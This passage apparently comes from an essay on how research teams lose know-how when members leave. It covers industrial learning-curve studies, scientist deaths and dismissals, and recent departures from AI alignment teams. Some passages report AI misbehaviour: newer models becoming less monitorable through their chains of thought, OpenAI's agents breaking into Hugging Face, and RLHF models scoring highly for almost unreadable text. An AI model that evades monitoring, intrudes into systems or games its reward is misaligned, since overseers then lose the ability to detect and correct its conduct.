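Researchers estimate λ from how costs respond to interruptions. If λ were 1, two yards that had each built 100 identical ships should be able to build the next one at the same cost, even if one yard built its ships in the past few months and the other built most of them two years ago. If the second yard's next ship costs more, a lower λ fits the data better. The method's weakness is that it counts any rise in cost after a slow period as forgetting unless the researchers have explained it in some other way.

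### Estimates from ships, pizza and aircraft

The best-known estimate comes from the Liberty ships, standard cargo vessels that American yards built in large numbers during the Second World War. *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (Argote, Beckman and Epple, 1990) compared output across several yards and estimated that a yard kept about 75% of its stock of experience from one month to the next. Argote, Beckman and Epple concluded that measuring learning by cumulative output significantly overstates how long it lasts.

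Pizza shops seemed to forget even faster. Darr, Argote and Epple (1995), in *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations*, collected weekly data for a year and a half from 36 stores of the same brand in southwestern Pennsylvania, run by ten franchisees. The cost of a pizza fell as a store gained experience, but that experience faded rapidly. Sune and Fernandez (2009), in *Organizational Forgetting in Higher Education*, give the study's retention rate as 47.4% a month.

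A study of aircraft production found much slower forgetting. According to Sune and Fernandez, the economist Lanier Benkard estimated in a study published in 2000 that Lockheed kept 61% of its stock of experience over a year while building its L-1011 airliner.

| Setting | Share of experience kept | Half-life | Left after a year without production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty shipyards | About 75% a month | 2.4 months | 3% |
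| Pizza stores | About 47% a month | Just under 1 month | About 0.01% |
| Aircraft manufacturer | About 61% a year | 17 months | 61% |

The last column is calculated from the rates, and the figure for pizza is hard to believe. A store that closed for a year would reopen with the same ovens and recipes, and its staff could still ask the franchisor for help. The monthly rate is probably a better measure of the efficiency that depends on recent practice, such as how well a particular crew works together on a busy evening, than of the store's knowledge as a whole.

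Suppliers to a car manufacturer lost their gains more slowly than any of these. *Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Vendor Quality Performance?* examines 2,732 quality improvement initiatives at 295 suppliers. Each year, the suppliers lost more than 16% of their quality gains from ordinary experience and 13% of those from deliberate improvement projects. If those losses compound, the half-lives are roughly four and five years. The study measures quality rather than cost, so its rates are not directly comparable with the others. Losses were smaller where suppliers had built their knowledge into technology than where it was held in routines or by people.

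### Did the shipyards forget at all?

The Liberty ship estimate has not held up well. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, rebuilt the data from primary sources in the US National Archives and estimated far lower rates of forgetting, which may well be zero.

The new data let Thompson control for changes in what the yards were building. A yard that switches to a different vessel needs more labour for a while, even if its workers remember everything about the old one. If a model leaves out the switch, this extra labour can look like lost knowledge.

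Labour per ship is also a doubtful measure of what a yard knew. An earlier study, *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 2001), showed that estimates of learning changed when they included new figures for the yards' investment in equipment. Some of the rise in productivity also came from letting the ships' quality fall. A yard that welded more carefully after a run of bad hulls might use more labour per ship, and so seem to have forgotten how to build ships quickly.

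Thompson's results show how much a retention rate can depend on what else researchers can measure, and the shipyard rate of 75% a month is a poor general rule. The pizza and aircraft estimates use other data, so Thompson's results do not overturn them.

### Learning that stays in the plant

Even when an organization's learning lasts, the knowledge may not reside in its workers. Levitt and colleagues followed nearly 200,000 cars through an assembly plant over one production year. The manufacturer had just redesigned the car, rearranged the line and put the workers into teams, so everyone had to learn the work almost from scratch. The plant averaged about 70 defects per car in mid-August, and eight weeks later the average had fallen by more than 80%.

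Seven weeks after the first shift started, the plant added a second one, whose workers had spent a week watching the first shift at their stations. Almost from its first day, the second shift made fewer defects per car than the first shift was making at the time. If the first shift's progress had lain mainly in its workers' skill, the second shift should have had to repeat much of that progress.

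A fifth of the assembly stations produced more than 80% of the defects, and the same stations tended to have many defects on both shifts. This also suggests a problem with the task or the equipment, which a plant can fix once for everybody. Days with many absences had only slightly more defects. The study concludes that the gains lay mostly in the plant's equipment and organization rather than in individual workers.

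When the second shift began, the plant still had the people who had solved its early problems, including the first shift, the engineers and the managers. Absent workers usually come back, and team members rotated through related tasks, so someone else could often cover. The study is strong evidence that newcomers can quickly use what an organization has learned while its experienced people are still there, but weaker evidence about what happens after those people leave.

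### Turnover or fading skill?

An organization can lose knowledge because people leave or because those who stay get out of practice, and a manager can't tell which from a retention rate alone. The cause matters because regular practice helps only with skills that fade, and a handover helps only when someone is leaving.

Early studies found little evidence linking forgetting to turnover. According to López and Suñé, the 1990 ship study found that hiring and firing made no significant difference to productivity. The researchers in the pizza study suggested high turnover as a possible cause of forgetting but could not confirm it. One explanation is that the way the shipyards were organized protected them from the effects of people leaving. Another, from López and Suñé, is that researchers had mostly compared observations too far apart in time to detect a short disruption.

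They therefore watched a single production line shift by shift for a year. Workers on the line, at a company that imported salted codfish, cut the fish into pieces with a mechanical saw. The job took little technical knowledge but a lot of dexterity, and new workers were slow because they were afraid of the blade. For part of the year, about three permanent employees did the cutting. At busy times, the company added temporary workers and permanent staff from other jobs, bringing the line to between six and ten people. The equipment, layout and supervisors hardly changed.

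López and Suñé measured each worker's experience as the number of shifts worked in the job, capped at 100, and averaged this across everyone on the shift. They report that productivity fell even as cumulative output kept growing, because inexperienced workers diluted the line's knowledge.

Whether this was forgetting depends on the definition. If three complete beginners join three cutters with 100 shifts each, average experience drops from 100 shifts to 50. López and Suñé count such a drop as organizational forgetting, but the original three can cut fish as well as ever. By the same definition, dismissing the beginners would count as learning. The study shows that a sudden influx of novices can make a group less productive, which matters for any team that hires quickly, but it is weaker evidence of what a team loses when an expert leaves.

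*On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* (David and Brachet, 2011) is the clearest attempt to separate the effects of turnover and fading skill. It combined data on ambulance companies with data on their staff and found that both contributed to forgetting, with turnover having twice the effect of fading skill. If the two effects are additive, turnover accounted for about two-thirds of the forgetting.

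Turnover probably matters more in an ambulance than in the car plant because a paramedic brings much of the necessary skill to each emergency, while a car worker works at a station that engineers have already improved. Car suppliers' knowledge lasted longer when it was built into technology, which fits this explanation. Nobody seems to have tested it by comparing the two kinds of work directly.

Departures can also do damage by breaking up working relationships. In *Manufacturing Productivity with Worker Turnover*, Moon, Bergemann and colleagues (2019) studied 52,214 workers at consumer electronics assembly factories in China, where annual turnover was above 300%. In the 2023 version, Moon and colleagues found that turnover made it harder for coworkers on a line to coordinate, because it weakened their relationships and the sharing of knowledge between them. A competent newcomer may still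 not know whom to ask, or when the person at the next station is about to fall behind.

How a group organizes its work affects how much a departure harms it. Sune and Fernandez describe an experiment by Rao and Argote in which clear roles and routines improved performance in groups that lost members but made no difference in groups that kept all their members. Sune and Fernandez also describe simulations by Kathleen Carley in which teams learned faster than hierarchies but suffered more from turnover.

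### What happens when a lecturer leaves

Sune and Fernandez studied university teaching, which is closer to research than fish cutting is. They looked at six semesters in the management department of a public university, during which 33 replacements of a lecturer or course coordinator affected the teaching of 25 subjects. They held 52 interviews of about an hour each with 30 members of staff.

The lecturers estimated that a newcomer needed at least three semesters to become an expert in a subject. In the first semester, the newcomer took about four times as long as usual to prepare a class. The course coordinator spent roughly an extra half hour a week helping the new lecturer, and the other lecturers noticed little additional work. Replacing a coordinator disrupted a course more than replacing a lecturer did, and the course took much longer to settle down.

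Replacing a lecturer was less disruptive in the third or so of courses where any lecturer could teach any part, because the remaining colleagues knew the material. Courses with full written materials and settled procedures also coped better, even when their lecturers had specialized in different parts, which suggests that good documentation can partly make up for having only one expert on a topic.

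These figures come from a pilot study based on people's recollections in a single department. Still, lecturing is skilled work that relies heavily on judgement, so the lecturers' estimates of the time a newcomer needs are more useful to a research team than a monthly retention rate for pizza production. Teaching differs from research mainly in that a course runs again the following year, so a new lecturer can inherit the slides and improve on them, while a new researcher is usually expected to do something that nobody has done before.

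### Why factory rates do not carry over to research

The learning curve depends on an organization making roughly the same thing repeatedly. A shipyard can compare the labour in its fortieth ship with that in its thirtieth. A research team's tenth paper is about a different problem from its ninth, so if it took twice as long, the problem may have been harder. Finishing a paper quickly also doesn't show that the team knew what it was doing.

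*Learning and Knowledge Depreciation in Professional Services* (Boone, Ganeshan and Hicks, 2008) examines learning and forgetting in a setting closer to research than a factory is. But professional firms complete a steady flow of paid jobs, and the pizza study, which followed 36 stores for about 78 weeks, had up to 2,800 weekly observations. An alignment team that publishes a few papers a year would produce far too little data to estimate λ, even if its papers were comparable.

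Technology also changes faster in AI than it did in a wartime shipyard. Because λ measures how much past experience still counts, a low value can reflect either knowledge that people have forgotten or knowledge that has become irrelevant. If a researcher still remembers how to train a type of model that nobody uses any more, the team has lost no knowledge, but a statistical model of its output would show a falling stock of experience.

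The car plant illustrates how disruptive a change can be even when everyone stays. The plant began building a second version of the car 17 weeks into the year and a third 13 weeks later. All three shared a platform, with similar frames and engines, but Levitt and colleagues found that each new version started with a much higher defect rate and also increased errors on the versions already in production. Alignment researchers face a bigger change whenever they move to a new generation of models.

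A single retention rate also treats all experience alike. Organizations may forget their failures more slowly than their successes, and a researcher can learn more from one well-understood mistake than from many routine runs. Studies of how scientists fare after a colleague dies or is dismissed avoid some of these problems, because they measure the effect of losing a particular person.

### When the last holder leaves

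Even without a retention rate, a team can roughly estimate its risk of forgetting by counting how many people have each piece of know-how. Software engineers do something similar when they work out a project's truck factor, the smallest number of people whose departure would stall the project.

If each person who holds a piece of know-how has a 25% chance of leaving in any year, independently of the others, and nobody passes the know-how on, then each holder has a 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625 chance of staying for two years and a 0.4375 chance of leaving within that time. The chance that all n holders leave within two years is 0.4375 raised to the power n. These assumptions are illustrative and do not come from data on alignment teams.

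People do not always leave independently. Several colleagues may resign together to start a company, or their employer may close their project. If there is also a 10% chance that the whole group leaves at once during the two years, the chance of losing every holder is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4375^n.

| Holders at the start | All gone within two years, if they leave independently | All gone within two years, with a 10% chance of a group departure |
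|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 49% |
| 2 | 19% | 27% |
| 3 | 8% | 18% |

Adding a second holder reduces the risk most in both columns. After that, the chance of a group departure keeps the risk at 10% or more, however many holders there are. Group departures matter even more in a team with little ordinary turnover. If each holder's yearly chance of leaving were only 10%, three holders leaving independently would all be gone within two years in fewer than 1% of cases, but the chance of a group departure would raise that to about 11%. A team worried about this would do better to have a holder in another group or office than to train a fourth person in the same one.

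The average retention rate in this example doesn't show how likely a team is to lose the knowledge entirely. If each holder has a 25% chance of leaving each year, a team keeps on average 56% of its holders after two years, whether it started with one or three. But a team that started with three will usually still have someone to ask, while a team that started with one may have nobody.

That remaining person can also train a successor, which the table ignores. Suppose that whenever some but not all of the holders leave during a year, those who remain train replacements for all of them before the next year begins. Without group departures, the two-year risk then falls from 19% to 12% for a team with two holders, and from 8% to 3% for a team with three. It stays at 44% for a team with one holder, because nobody is left to train a successor once that person leaves.

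## Who bears the loss when a researcher leaves

Counting the people who hold a skill shows how likely a team is to lose it altogether, but not who is worse off when one of them leaves. The loss may fall on the whole department, on the leaver's few close collaborators, or on everyone in the field. Ordinary resignations are poor evidence because people often leave projects that are already going badly, and their colleagues might have produced less even if they had stayed. Economists have therefore studied deaths and political dismissals, whose timing had little to do with how the research was going.

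### Deaths of scientists and inventors

In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) followed the coauthors of 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly while still active in research, at an average age of 57. They found 5,267 of these coauthors on the faculties of American medical schools and matched nearly all of them with similar scientists who had worked with an eminent scientist who did not die. They then compared how the two groups' output changed, giving more weight to papers in frequently cited journals.

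After the death, the coauthors' output fell by about 8% relative to the comparison group, or by about 5% excluding papers written with the star. The decline took three or four years to become statistically significant, and output showed no sign of recovering.

The loss of the star's labor doesn't explain this decline well. The average coauthor had last published with the star nine years earlier, and frequent or recent coauthors did not lose significantly more than the rest. Losses were larger among coauthors who worked on the most similar topics, for whom the study reports a fall of 12.2%, and among coauthors of the most cited stars. Losses were not clearly different for coauthors whose star had good connections to funding panels, which counts against the idea that the stars had mainly helped their coauthors get grants. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the coauthors had lost a source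 of ideas, though they call their case circumstantial and cannot rule out that some stars had influence with journal editors.

Younger coauthors suffered most. The effect shrank with experience and was indistinguishable from zero for people who had finished their training more than 25 years earlier. *Attack Resilience of the Evolving Scientific Collaboration Network* found that collaborators' networks developed much as usual after a star's sudden death, so the coauthors seem to have kept finding new people to work with, and the star may have been easier to replace as a collaborator than as a source of ideas.

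Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-specific capital and innovation*, used American tax and patent records to study inventors whose co-inventors had died. They identified 4,714 inventors who died at 60 or younger and paired each with a living inventor of the same age who had applied for the same number of patents. Eight years after a death, the surviving co-inventors earned 4% less than the comparison group, or about $7,000 a year. Their patent output, weighted by later citations, was 15% lower.

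Other inventors at the same employer did not suffer. In firms with fewer than 2,000 employees, they became slightly more likely to be employed and produced slightly more patents, perhaps because the death improved their chances of promotion or gave them a larger share of the firm's resources. The death also had no clear effect on people who had worked with one of the dead inventor's co-inventors but never with the inventor who died.

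Most of the loss came from patents the two inventors could no longer produce together, and it was greatest for pairs who had collaborated extensively. Jaravel and colleagues attribute it to "team-specific capital", skills and knowledge useful only within a particular working relationship. Their results suggest that this capital builds up over several joint projects and does not simply reflect how well two people suit each other from the start, so a new hire of equal ability would not restore it at once. The loss was also larger when the dead inventor had earned more than the survivor, and was not significant when the dead inventor had earned less.

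The two studies differ on how much closeness matters. This is probably because most of the medical scientists ran their own laboratories and had stopped working with the star long before, so they had little joint work left to lose. An alignment researcher whose colleague resigns mid-project is in a position more like the inventors'.

### Dismissals in Nazi Germany

In April 1933 the Nazi government passed a law that expelled Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, to which most German professors belonged. By the end of 1934 it had removed 13.6% of the country's university physicists, 13.1% of its chemists and 18.3% of its mathematicians. Some departments lost many people and others lost nobody. *Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger, 2009) uses this difference to examine how losing colleagues affected the scientists who stayed, with data on every physicist, chemist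 and mathematician at the 33 German universities from 1925 to 1938.

Waldinger found that scientists in the departments that lost the most colleagues published no less than scientists in departments that lost none, even when he compared only people with the same specialism, such as theoretical physicists. But losing a coauthor of average quality reduced a scientist's output by about 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry. Coauthors who had not published with the dismissed colleague in the previous four years had no drop in output.

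The coauthor estimates come from the working paper. The published article, *Peer effects in science* (Waldinger, 2012), again reports no effects within departments and adds that even very good scientists did not affect the productivity of their local peers. Students are an exception, as an earlier version of the article found that the quality of the local faculty was very important for PhD students, who did not yet have a professional network outside their university.

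| | Close collaborators | Others at the same workplace |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths of eminent life scientists | Output down 8%; close and recent coauthors not clearly worse off than others | Not studied, except that coauthors there lost no more than coauthors elsewhere |
| Dismissals in Germany | Output down 13% (physics) or 16.5% (chemistry), for recent coauthors only | No loss among professors |
| Deaths of inventors | Citation-weighted patents down 15% after eight years | No loss; slight gains |

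A department still loses the work the missing person would have done. The scientists whom the Nazis dismissed were often the best in their fields, and universities could not fill most of the vacancies quickly. Waldinger's later study, *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, compared the damage from the dismissals with that from Allied bombing of university buildings. It found that losing scientists did more harm than losing buildings, and that the harm lasted longer.

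An alignment team is more like a group of coauthors than a university department, because its members usually share code, models and papers. The company's other research teams are more like colleagues in the same department. If the pattern carries over, a resignation will badly hurt a handful of people, but a manager looking at the whole research division's output may not notice any change.

A researcher who resigns, unlike one who dies, may still answer questions. A coauthor who moves to another university can even finish the paper, but one who moves to a competing AI company usually can't, so for joint work that departure may be nearly as final as a dismissal was in 1933. Because the studies measure papers, patents and pay, they could also miss a decline in a team's judgement.

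### What happens to the field

A field can gain contributors when it loses a leading figure. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) found that after an eminent life scientist died, former collaborators published less in the star's area, while outsiders who had not collaborated with the star published markedly more. The working-paper version, which covered 452 deaths, put the outsiders' average increase at 8.6%. Their articles were also more likely than usual to become highly cited.

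The outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge the star while the star was alive. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2015) report in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* that even after the star's death, intellectual, social and resource barriers kept outsiders from entering areas that were hostile to their ideas. They conclude that star scientists hold on to their position "a bit too long".

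The newcomers drew on different earlier research. They brought new ideas to the area but did not continue the star's work, and would have had little reason to learn how the star's laboratory did things. A field can therefore prosper while some of its know-how is forgotten. This is a loss only if someone needs that know-how again, as the American warhead programme did when it had to resume making Fogbank.

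Alignment research may see less of this renewal when somebody changes jobs, because a prominent researcher who moves to another company continues to lead the same area. Access is also a barrier to outsiders, who need a company's permission to study the most capable models.

### Knowing whom to ask

When a researcher leaves, close collaborators lose that person's knowledge and part of the group's transactive memory, the psychologist Daniel Wegner's term for a group's shared knowledge of which member knows what. In a group with good transactive memory, a researcher can work with evaluation code they don't fully understand, as long as they know which colleague to ask and can trust the answer.

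Diane Liang, Richard Moreland and Linda Argote tested the value of training together in 1995, with groups of three students who learned to assemble a radio from a kit. Some groups trained together, while the members of others trained alone. A week later, each group had to recall the procedure and build a radio together. The groups that had trained together remembered more and made fewer mistakes. In video recordings, their members divided the work between specialists, coordinated more smoothly and trusted one another's expertise more. These differences statistically accounted for their better performance.

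To test whether group training had simply taught people how to work in groups, Moreland, Argote and Ranga Krishnan trained some students in groups and then moved them into new groups for the test. These students did about as badly as those who had trained alone. They had as much practice with the radio and with teamwork as students who stayed in their original groups, but they didn't know the particular people they now had to work with.

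Moreland and Larissa Myaskovsky showed in 2000 that people could learn who in their group knows what by reading about it. They trained students alone, then gave them written information about each other's skills, and these students' groups did as well as groups that had trained together. It is thus much easier to write down who knows what than to write down most of the knowledge itself.

Kyle Lewis and colleagues found in 2007 that when only some members of a group were replaced, those who remained tended to keep their old division of labour, even where it did not suit the newcomers' skills, and the group did worse. The problem was smaller when the experimenters asked the remaining members, before the task, to think about what they knew as a group.

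These were brief experiments with students and a task with a known solution, so we can't infer much from them about the size of the effect in a research team. But they show that a reorganization can damage a team's memory even if no one resigns. A company that disbands an alignment team and moves its members to other departments still employs everyone who has the knowledge, but their new colleagues don't know what they can do, and their old colleagues may stop asking them.

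### One employer's loss is another's gain

A researcher who changes jobs, unlike one who dies, can use their know-how for another employer. Management scholars call the new employer's side of this "learning by hiring." Jaeyong Song, Paul Almeida and Geraldine Wu studied it in 2003 using the patents of engineers who had moved from American companies to foreign ones. The hiring companies learned more from a recruit's former employer when they were less committed to their existing ways of doing things, when the recruit's expertise was far from their own, and when the recruit worked outside their core technologies.

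Some knowledge also flows back. In a 2010 study of semiconductor patents, Rafael Corredoira and Lori Rosenkopf found that companies became more likely to cite the patents of firms that had hired their former employees. The people who stay may keep in touch with the leaver, or just pay more attention to the new employer's work. The effect was stronger when the employee had moved to a distant firm, probably because companies already knew what their neighbours were working on.

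This is a reason to doubt the claim in *Pathways to AGI* that the discoveries of safety researchers who left OpenAI will have little direct effect on OpenAI's models. OpenAI can read what they publish at Anthropic and may be quicker than most to see its value. But patents are public by design, and a company can cite only what it can read. If alignment teams publish less of their work, as Google DeepMind's team has so far done with its mitigations for severe risks, a company will learn less from the researchers it has lost.

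### Departures from alignment teams, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI's departures are the best documented. In July 2023 the company set up its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems more capable than themselves. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and spread its remaining members across the company. Leike said publicly that safety had become a lower priority than shipping products. He then joined Anthropic to lead work on the same problem.

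Others have followed him. The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team* reports that Andrea Vallone moved to Leike's team after three years at OpenAI, where she had founded the Model Policy research team. In her last year there, she led research on how models should respond to users who become emotionally dependent on them or show signs of mental distress. OpenAI had research on this subject when it released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o, but no release check for it. OpenAI keeps the colleagues she trained and whatever rules they wrote, while Anthropic gains someone who knows the reasons behind those rules. The study of engineers suggests that Anthropic will have learned most from hiring her if it had little expertise of its own on the subject.

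Some researchers who leave take their know-how out of the field. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that researchers responsible for safeguards publicly left both OpenAI and Anthropic within about a week in February 2026. One of them, Mrinank Sharma, had led Anthropic's safeguards research team and wrote in his farewell letter that he hoped to study poetry. No other AI company gains from a departure like that. But his team had published its main method for blocking jailbreaks, and the other members stayed to work on it.

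In the same month, OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team and moved its handful of members to other roles. Despite its name, the team had mainly explained the company's mission to employees and the public, so OpenAI probably lost little research skill. The radio experiments suggest that the greater loss was in what the members could do together.

The leadership of OpenAI's safety work has also changed repeatedly. Johannes Heidecke, who had been at the company since 2021, became its head of safety systems in 2024, after Lilian Weng. Stan reports in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (2026) that Heidecke was leaving in July 2026, as OpenAI merged its safety and research teams under Mia Glaese. The merger placed OpenAI's safety organization under a research leader for the second time in less than two years. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems while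 the company looked for a permanent one. In early October, according to Infobae, David Robinson also resigned. He had led the drafting of the safety reports that accompany OpenAI's major releases, and published an essay calling the company's culture broken. OpenAI replied that it was continuing to strengthen its safety practices.

A merger of this kind could help safety researchers learn of changes sooner and pass on more of what they know, because they sit beside the people training the models. It could also draw them into other work until nobody maintains the skills they had as a separate team. OpenAI has not published anything that shows which is happening.

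Some researchers return after leaving. Aleksander Madry joined OpenAI in 2023 and led its Preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks from the company's models, until OpenAI moved him to research on reasoning in mid-2024. He left in May 2026 to work on making AI useful in the economy, and announced in October that he would return to work on safety with the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Infobae quotes him as saying that his absence had turned out more like a sabbatical. Pachocki said he had asked Madry to return and valued his judgement. Weng may also be rejoining OpenAI, according to a report cited by Axios, though to work on AI systems that improve their successors.

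Rehiring can recover judgement that a company never wrote down, and after five months Madry's was presumably still fresh. Rehiring helps less with anything that has changed in the meantime. By October, more than two years had passed since Madry ran the Preparedness team, and in that time OpenAI had, for the first time, given a model its highest rating for cyber risk.

Publicized departures are not representative of all departures. Newspapers report on leaders and on people who quarrel with their employer, but seldom on an engineer who was the only one to understand a training script. None of these accounts states how many people could still do the leaver's work, so readers can't tell whether the team lost the ability to do it.

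### One line of research and three dismissals

Chain-of-thought monitoring is a good line of research to follow through several job moves. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, its chain of thought, before it answers, and researchers call the model monitorable if people can detect signs of misbehaviour by reading those steps. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* traces the research from 2025, when Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak led a paper arguing that AI companies should preserve monitorability. Neither worked at OpenAI then. Their coauthors included Jasmine Wang and leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, so people at several companies already had the know-how.

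The three later worked at OpenAI, where they could study models that outsiders could not. Korbak investigated why the newest models had become less monitorable. In the summer of 2026, Balesni helped write a proposal that companies agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot see. He says he shared a version without company secrets with an outside researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, after OpenAI authorized him to discuss it. Meanwhile, researchers at OpenAI used chains of thought to investigate how OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July.

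OpenAI fired Korbak, Balesni and Wang around the start of October 2026. Its security staff had asked them to unlock their personal phones, and The Wall Street Journal reports that a week later the company dismissed them in simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. Neither their open letter nor OpenAI's reply mentions a handover. Colleagues may have shared enough of the work to continue it, but a person dismissed in this way has no chance to explain unfinished work.

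OpenAI gave its reasons in a statement on 9 October, which Financial Express quotes at length. An internal investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and had uncovered a significant breach of trust beyond what they had described in their letter. OpenAI said the decision had nothing to do with their raising safety concerns, that it had never dismissed anyone for doing so, and that it forgives good-faith mistakes. It did not publish the evidence, because it generally keeps employment matters private. A spokeswoman later told The Wall Street Journal that the company had not approved the messaging app Signal, on which some of the three had used disappearing messages, but that this was not the only reason for the decision.

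In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny mishandling information. They write that they were not the source of a press report about less monitorable designs, and that as far as they know they never dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Korbak had worked with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, on the Hugging Face investigation while OpenAI was still developing its policies for such work. Balesni had consulted his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang had received access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked for that access to be removed. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes. OpenAI said it had no problem with the access itself. The three also say they never received a written explanation of what they had allegedly mishandled. The Associated Press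 (2026) reports that Balesni said on X he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety before its near-term interests.

An outsider cannot settle this dispute because the evidence is inside the company. The work the three did is easier to describe. The second column of the table is based on their letter.

| | Work at OpenAI | What is public | What an outsider cannot assess |
|---|---|---|---|
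| Korbak | Monitorability, including the cause of its decline in the newest models; coauthor of the company's safety strategy; METR's technical contact in the Hugging Face investigation | The 2025 paper, written before he joined; METR's report on the incident | Whether colleagues could repeat his diagnosis of the decline |
| Wang | Co-led the programme on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough); coined "pacing" as a term for slowing AI development | The petition that popularized the term, which 394 OpenAI employees signed | How far the programme had got, and who else can run it |
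| Balesni | Alignment evaluations, the science of misalignment and monitorability; part of the Hugging Face investigation; commitments between companies | The 2025 paper, written before he joined | Which evaluations depended on him, and whether his contacts at other companies will deal with a successor |

The general know-how in this line of research looks safe. Many people contributed to the 2025 paper, and OpenAI has published research on measuring monitorability, released its tests and said it continues to invest significant resources in the subject. Knowledge about the newest models is easier to lose. If Korbak understood something about their decline that his colleagues didn't, OpenAI has lost it. Another employer would not gain much either, because he no longer has access to those models and is not allowed to discuss what he learned from them.

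OpenAI also lost three people with overlapping expertise at once. Sharing knowledge among two or three people on the same team gives little protection when they leave together. Korbak's knowledge of METR's staff and working methods was also a form of transactive memory, but it connected two organizations. This knowledge is hard to hand over in writing because it rests partly on trust.

The people who remain may also share less. Korbak and colleagues wrote that the dismissals had made former coworkers afraid to speak openly, and Korbak later said that some were afraid to talk to outside organizations. Both accounts are second-hand and come from one side of a dispute. OpenAI says that many of its researchers work productively with outside organizations. Later in October, it announced a pilot in which researchers from METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research had assessed its safety systems from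 inside the company, so the cooperation did not end with the dismissals. METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings.

### What leavers may not pass on

Contracts restrict what researchers may tell outsiders after they leave, and sometimes where they may work, but seldom stop them from teaching their colleagues before they go.

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign non-disparagement terms, which barred them for life from criticizing the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologized, and the company removed the terms from its exit documents. It told former employees that it would not enforce existing terms unless both sides had agreed not to criticize each other. The terms covered judgements, such as a researcher's view that a safety test was weak or that managers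 had ignored its result, rather than technical secrets. Other alignment teams might have learned from hearing those judgements.

Non-compete clauses keep a person from working for a rival for some time. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, does not enforce them against ordinary employees, which is one reason researchers there can change employers within days. British courts do enforce them if they are reasonable. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had used non-competes of up to a year for some staff in Britain, whom it kept paying during that time. A researcher who spends a year away from current models gets out of practice, and what they knew about the old ones becomes less relevant, so their know-how declines without benefiting anybody.

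Confidentiality terms are the most common restriction and the hardest to interpret. They normally continue after the job ends, and in the United States trade secret law applies whether or not an employee has signed anything. Companies do go to court over them. Axios reports that Apple is suing OpenAI, which now employs more than 400 former Apple staff, for allegedly using Apple's internal codenames to extract confidential information from job candidates.

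The law lets people keep their general skill but forbids them to disclose particular secrets, which can include failures. The official commentary on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, on which most American states base their law, gives the example of long and expensive research proving that a process will not work. In alignment research it can be hard to separate the secret from the skill. Someone who has watched an unpublished training method fail six times will be suspicious of similar methods for the rest of their career, whatever their contract says. They can steer a new team away from the method but may not be free to explain why, so the team has to take their word for it and will not learn to recognize the problem.

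A new employer's terms can stop a researcher from answering their old team's questions. Colleagues can ask most easily before the researcher leaves, but they may not yet know what to ask.

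## Experimental judgement: knowing what to run and what to distrust

A colleague who takes over a departing researcher's project will probably ask which settings to use, but may not think to ask how the researcher could tell when a run had gone wrong. Both answers draw on experimental judgement, which has at least four parts:

- Choosing a question. Researchers who wanted to reproduce OpenAI's methods for training assistants started with its older work on summaries, because a bad summary is easier to spot than a mistake in 800 lines of code.
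- Choosing settings. The same researchers had to decide how to mark the end of a text, and the wrong choice produces a model that doesn't know when to stop.
- Telling a bug from a finding. Their models predicted people's choices unexpectedly well when those people had apparently been unsure, which could be a discovery or a misread column of data.
- Knowing when an evaluation no longer measures what it claims to. Two of their models earned rising scores for text that had become almost unreadable.

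All these examples come from attempts to reproduce OpenAI's early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. These attempts are unusually well documented because the people who made them published lists of what they had to work out for themselves.

### How RLHF works

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, divide the method into three steps. Developers first fine-tune a language model on examples that people have written, such as summaries of Reddit posts. People then compare pairs of outputs, and the developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which one a person would choose. The reward model gives each output a score r. It puts the chance that a person prefers output A to output B at:

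P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of one point means 73%.

In the last step the language model writes new outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the language model to score higher. The quantity it tries to increase is:

R = r − β × KL

KL measures how far the model has drifted from the one produced in the first step, and β sets how heavily that drift is penalized. The penalty is there because a reward model is trained only on ordinary text and may give high scores to strange text that no person would like.

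OpenAI introduced PPO in 2017 and tested it on video games and simulated robots. It used PPO to train language models from human feedback in 2019 and applied the method to summarizing Reddit posts in 2020. It released code with the papers, so outsiders had much more to work from than the physicists who tried to copy the TEA laser.

### What the code left unexplained

Code specifies what a program does but seldom explains why. Ben Bales wrote in *Details of implementation of machine learning algorithms* (2022), a post on a statistics blog, that reinforcement learning results can be hard to reproduce even from shared code, because the code contains many details that nobody has fully explained in words.

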